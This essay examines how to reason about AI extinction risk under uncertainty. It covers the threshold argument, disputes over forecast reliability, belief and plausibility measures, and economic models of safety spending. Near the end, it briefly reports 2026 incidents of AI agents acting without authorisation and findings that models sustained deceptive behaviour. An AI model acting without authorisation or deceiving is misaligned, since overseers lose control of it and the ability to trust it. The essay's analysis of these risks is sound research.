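The writer Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that it is a fallacy to reason that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but it would be absurd to find that reassuring.

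Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and suggests that disasters that kill everyone may be so rare that only strong evidence should make people expect one. But the rate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%. This comparison is rather loose, since those species evolved rather than being built, but he only needs to show that there is no single obvious historical rate.

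Alexander argues that extinction isn't unlikely just because it is one of a hundred possible futures. Anyone can list a hundred things the aliens might want, he says, from studying humans to buying uranium, but the length of the list doesn't affect how dangerous they are. The possibilities needn't be equally likely. People also can't assume that a danger is absent because nobody has proved it exists, as some did when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans.

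Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Someone with poor evidence should stay close to the probability of extinction they assigned before seeing it, and Cowen hasn't shown that this probability should be close to zero.

However, Alexander doesn't quote an important part of Cowen's case. Cowen imagines a critic who asks whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that the calm of recent decades is already ending, with or without AI, so "ongoing stasis" isn't an option. If Americans hold back, he expects China to shape the technology instead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He adds that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. If these claims are true, slowing AI down would have large downsides and reduce the risk little, if at all. The threshold probability would then be high, and a person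 could reject a slowdown without thinking that AI is safe. Cowen also supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some. This is consistent with his argument because that work is cheap.

These claims are also predictions. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, it is hard to see how Cowen can be agnostic about the danger of AI yet fairly confident that a pause would leave Americans worse off and that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

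Cowen doesn't seem to have changed his mind since. Two months after his essay, in the podcast announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state. He also told the magazine *The Point* that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. Both remarks are a better basis for his position than radical uncertainty, because people can assess them by examining the evidence.

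### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander himself makes the doubtful claim that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. This is reasonable for made-up words, because a reader has no more reason to accept the statement than to deny it.

Total uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction doesn't justify a probability of 50%. AI could wipe out humanity in the 2030s, the 2040s or the 2050s, but in at most one of those decades. If total uncertainty meant 50%, the probabilities of these three outcomes would add up to 150%. One could instead divide the future into extinction, survival under the control of machines, and survival under human control, and give each a probability of one third. Alexander rightly objects to getting 1% by listing a hundred scenarios, but getting 50% by listing two uses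 the same method.

The rule would also support opposite policies. Someone totally uncertain about the effects of slowing AI down would have to assign a 50% chance to a slowdown leading to extinction, perhaps because nobody develops a cure for some future plague in time.

Alexander uses this rule to challenge Cowen, not to reach his own estimate of 33%. He argues that if Cowen can tell that extinction is a *distant* possibility, Cowen must have some information and should say what it is. That demand is fair, but a person who knows nothing about a risk has no probability to put into the threshold formula, and 50% is no better supported than 1%.

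### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for such a figure. They therefore accept the logic of the threshold argument and dispute its premise about the evidence, which is the right one to dispute.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes, because they don't show whether people can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it. Astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal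 judgement, and those in the 2022 tournament mostly explained their figures with the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, so she would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which forecaster is better using one common scoring rule, and about a trillion using another.

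The example depends on the even spread, which includes very few events rare enough to reveal the second forecaster's error. If she gave 1% to each of 500 independent events that were truly one in a million, she would expect about five to happen, and if none did, that would be strong evidence against her. So people could test forecasters on rare events if they had hundreds of suitable ones and could wait for the results. But a good record on floods or bank failures would still be weak evidence of skill at predicting human extinction.

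Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, but in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, they are forecasting the same unprecedented event. Numbers at least let others see how far two people disagree and what would change their minds. Forecasters can also be tested on nearer events, such as the pace of technical progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful.

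The reply is more convincing as a defence of making forecasts than of governments relying on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a probability without a good explanation is no easier to justify to the public than a hunch.

A commenter on their essay raises another difficulty. The threshold formula uses the probability of disaster *without* the precaution. Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody deflects it. With AI, developers already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. A forecaster who expects governments to act in time may give a low figure, and it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason for them not to act. Williams's 70% is at least the right kind of estimate,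 since it assumes no regulation or slowdown.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. To see what this means, let B be the benefit of a policy apart from any effect on extinction. The threshold becomes

p > (C − B)/(rL).

If B is at least as large as C, the threshold is zero or less, so there is no need to estimate p. For example, better protection against digital theft of an AI system might be worth its cost to an AI company and its customers even if the stolen system could not endanger humanity.

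Such policies are an excellent place to start, but a government that adopted no others would be ignoring the risk, since each is worth adopting without it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, has $900 million of other benefits and removes a thousandth of the risk. If we count only the 340 million Americans, at $10 million per life, L is $3.4 quadrillion and the threshold is about 0.003%. The superforecasters' median is more than a hundred times that. Rejecting the programme because it would lose $100 million if the risk were negligible seems far too strict, unless there is reason to doubt that it would remove even a thousandth of the risk.

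Another commenter makes the opposite point, that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. A rule against publishing powerful AI models might look wasteful if the risk is 0.01% but sensible if it is 10%. Someone who rejects the rule because the estimates are unreliable is in effect acting on the low estimate.

### Estimating ignorance as well as probability

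One response to unreliable probabilities is to ask experts for more than one number. Lohn (2026) explains how in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, using the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6, rather than the 1/3 you might get by counting only the visible sides. Lohn calls this Belief. Plausibility is whatever the evidence against a star leaves open. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

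An expert can describe a possible catastrophe in the same way with three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that it will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of people concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. The same probability can express very different states of mind:

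| C, N and I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The top row describes someone who knows a lot and thinks extinction fairly unlikely, and the second describes someone who knows next to nothing. The last two rows show how the concerned group and the sceptics could find the evidence for extinction equally strong and still differ 250-fold in probability, because they disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that this is the case, and other research on the two groups suggests that they also disagree about the evidence for extinction. He recommends that policymakers find out by also asking experts how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it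 is.

The questions are good, but the arithmetic is less reliable when analysts combine several experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 4.2% for both measures. If the experts are instead ignorant about the remainder, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that all these numbers are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

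It is also unclear which number to use in a threshold argument. For a person in the second row of the table, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. Using Belief would treat almost complete ignorance as a reason for calm, which is the mistake Alexander accuses Cowen of making, while using Plausibility would treat it as a sign that extinction is nearly certain. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to motivate "more aggressive policy action", but a claim can be highly plausible in his sense merely because nobody has any evidence against it, as is true of many bare possibilities. The probability of 25% is no safer to use, since it comes from comparing two very small amounts of evidence. The table does show that someone in the second row could easily change their mind, so it may be worth paying for research before doing anything expensive.

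Some forecasters support the idea. According to Lohn, the researchers whose studies produced these estimates have since said that frameworks other than a single probability deserve more weight.

### Waiting for better evidence

Governments can't always wait for that research. If they act on weak evidence, they may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

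The dilemma is least severe for measures that produce evidence, such as testing new systems and requiring companies to report accidents. Like the dam inspection, these are valuable as long as the results could change a decision and arrive in time. People have to learn about extinction risk from smaller events, because no one could learn from an extinction afterward, and then judge how much they can infer from those events.

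In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted without authorisation. These incidents are direct evidence that one step in many accounts of catastrophe can happen in practice, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a mere possibility.

How much incidents of AI agents misbehaving should change a person's estimate of extinction risk depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone thought such incidents 90% likely by now if AI is going to cause extinction and 30% likely if it isn't. The incidents triple the odds, so an estimate of 0.1% should rise to 0.3%, and one of 10% to 25%. If the second figure were 80% instead of 30%, an estimate of 10% should rise only to about 11%. A pessimist who always expected agents to misbehave therefore has little reason to become more pessimistic, while a sceptic who said they never would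 should revise their view substantially.

Extinction would take much more than unauthorised actions. The systems would have to be able to kill everyone, and people would have to fail to stop them. Lohn makes a similar point about two earlier findings, that some models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and that models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. Experts still don't know how real crises would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

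### How much to spend if only people now alive count

Jones calculates how much a country should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in response. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones grants that spending 4% wasn't necessarily right, and he builds a model to calculate the right amount.

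The model assumes that AI will be developed and will pose a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and further spending would achieve less and less. The model gives no weight to future generations.

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120 years because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and he discounts the future by 1% a year. A 1% risk is then an expected loss of 1.2 years of consumption per person, of which spending can save at most 0.6. To check whether any spending is worthwhile, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10) and the amount that spending could save (0.6). The result is 3, so the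 first dollar spent yields about three dollars of benefit.

If the risk were a third as large, the first dollar would only break even, so the threshold is about 0.33%. Jones's multiplication slightly understates what early spending achieves, and solving his model without this approximation gives a threshold of about 0.24%. The next table shows the best level of annual spending at a 1% risk and the threshold under other assumptions.

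| Assumption | Best spending at a 1% risk | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.24% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% |
| Both of the last two | nothing | 1.8% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.08% |

This is a threshold argument. If the risk fell a thousandfold to 0.001%, the best amount to spend under the model would be zero in every row. Jones notes that under his baseline assumptions it is already zero at 0.1%.

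The expert estimates fall on both sides of the baseline threshold of 0.24%. The tournament's figures cover the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, while the model's risk falls within one decade. Spread evenly, the AI experts' median of 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, above the threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05%, well below it. The risk may not be spread evenly, and someone who expects most of it in the next decade should use a higher figure.

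Jones deals with uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The risk varies between 0% and 2%, and the other main inputs also vary widely. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP a year. The best amount is at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, which shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one particular choice of inputs. But Jones chose the ranges, and a sceptic who thinks the risk is almost certainly below 0.1% would choose others and find that the best amount is zero in far more of the runs.

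Estimates of how well safety spending would work are even harder to defend than estimates of the risk. Lashkari points out that people knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, whereas it is less clear what investment in AI safety would consist of. The baseline recommendation of 15.8% of American GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, roughly sixteen times what Lashkari says the country was investing in AI itself, and it is hard to imagine what most of that money would buy. He also doubts that one can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. A slowdown would deprive people of some of the benefits of AI, and Jones's model leaves out that loss.

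*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, and they infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their calculation assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, so it measures the value of complete safety, which no one can currently buy.

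Counting only Americans again, a smaller programme costing $1 billion is worth the money at a risk of 0.05% per decade if it removes at least 1/1,700 of that risk. Even people who accept the superforecasters' figure could therefore support it, but they would first need some evidence that it would reduce the risk by that much.
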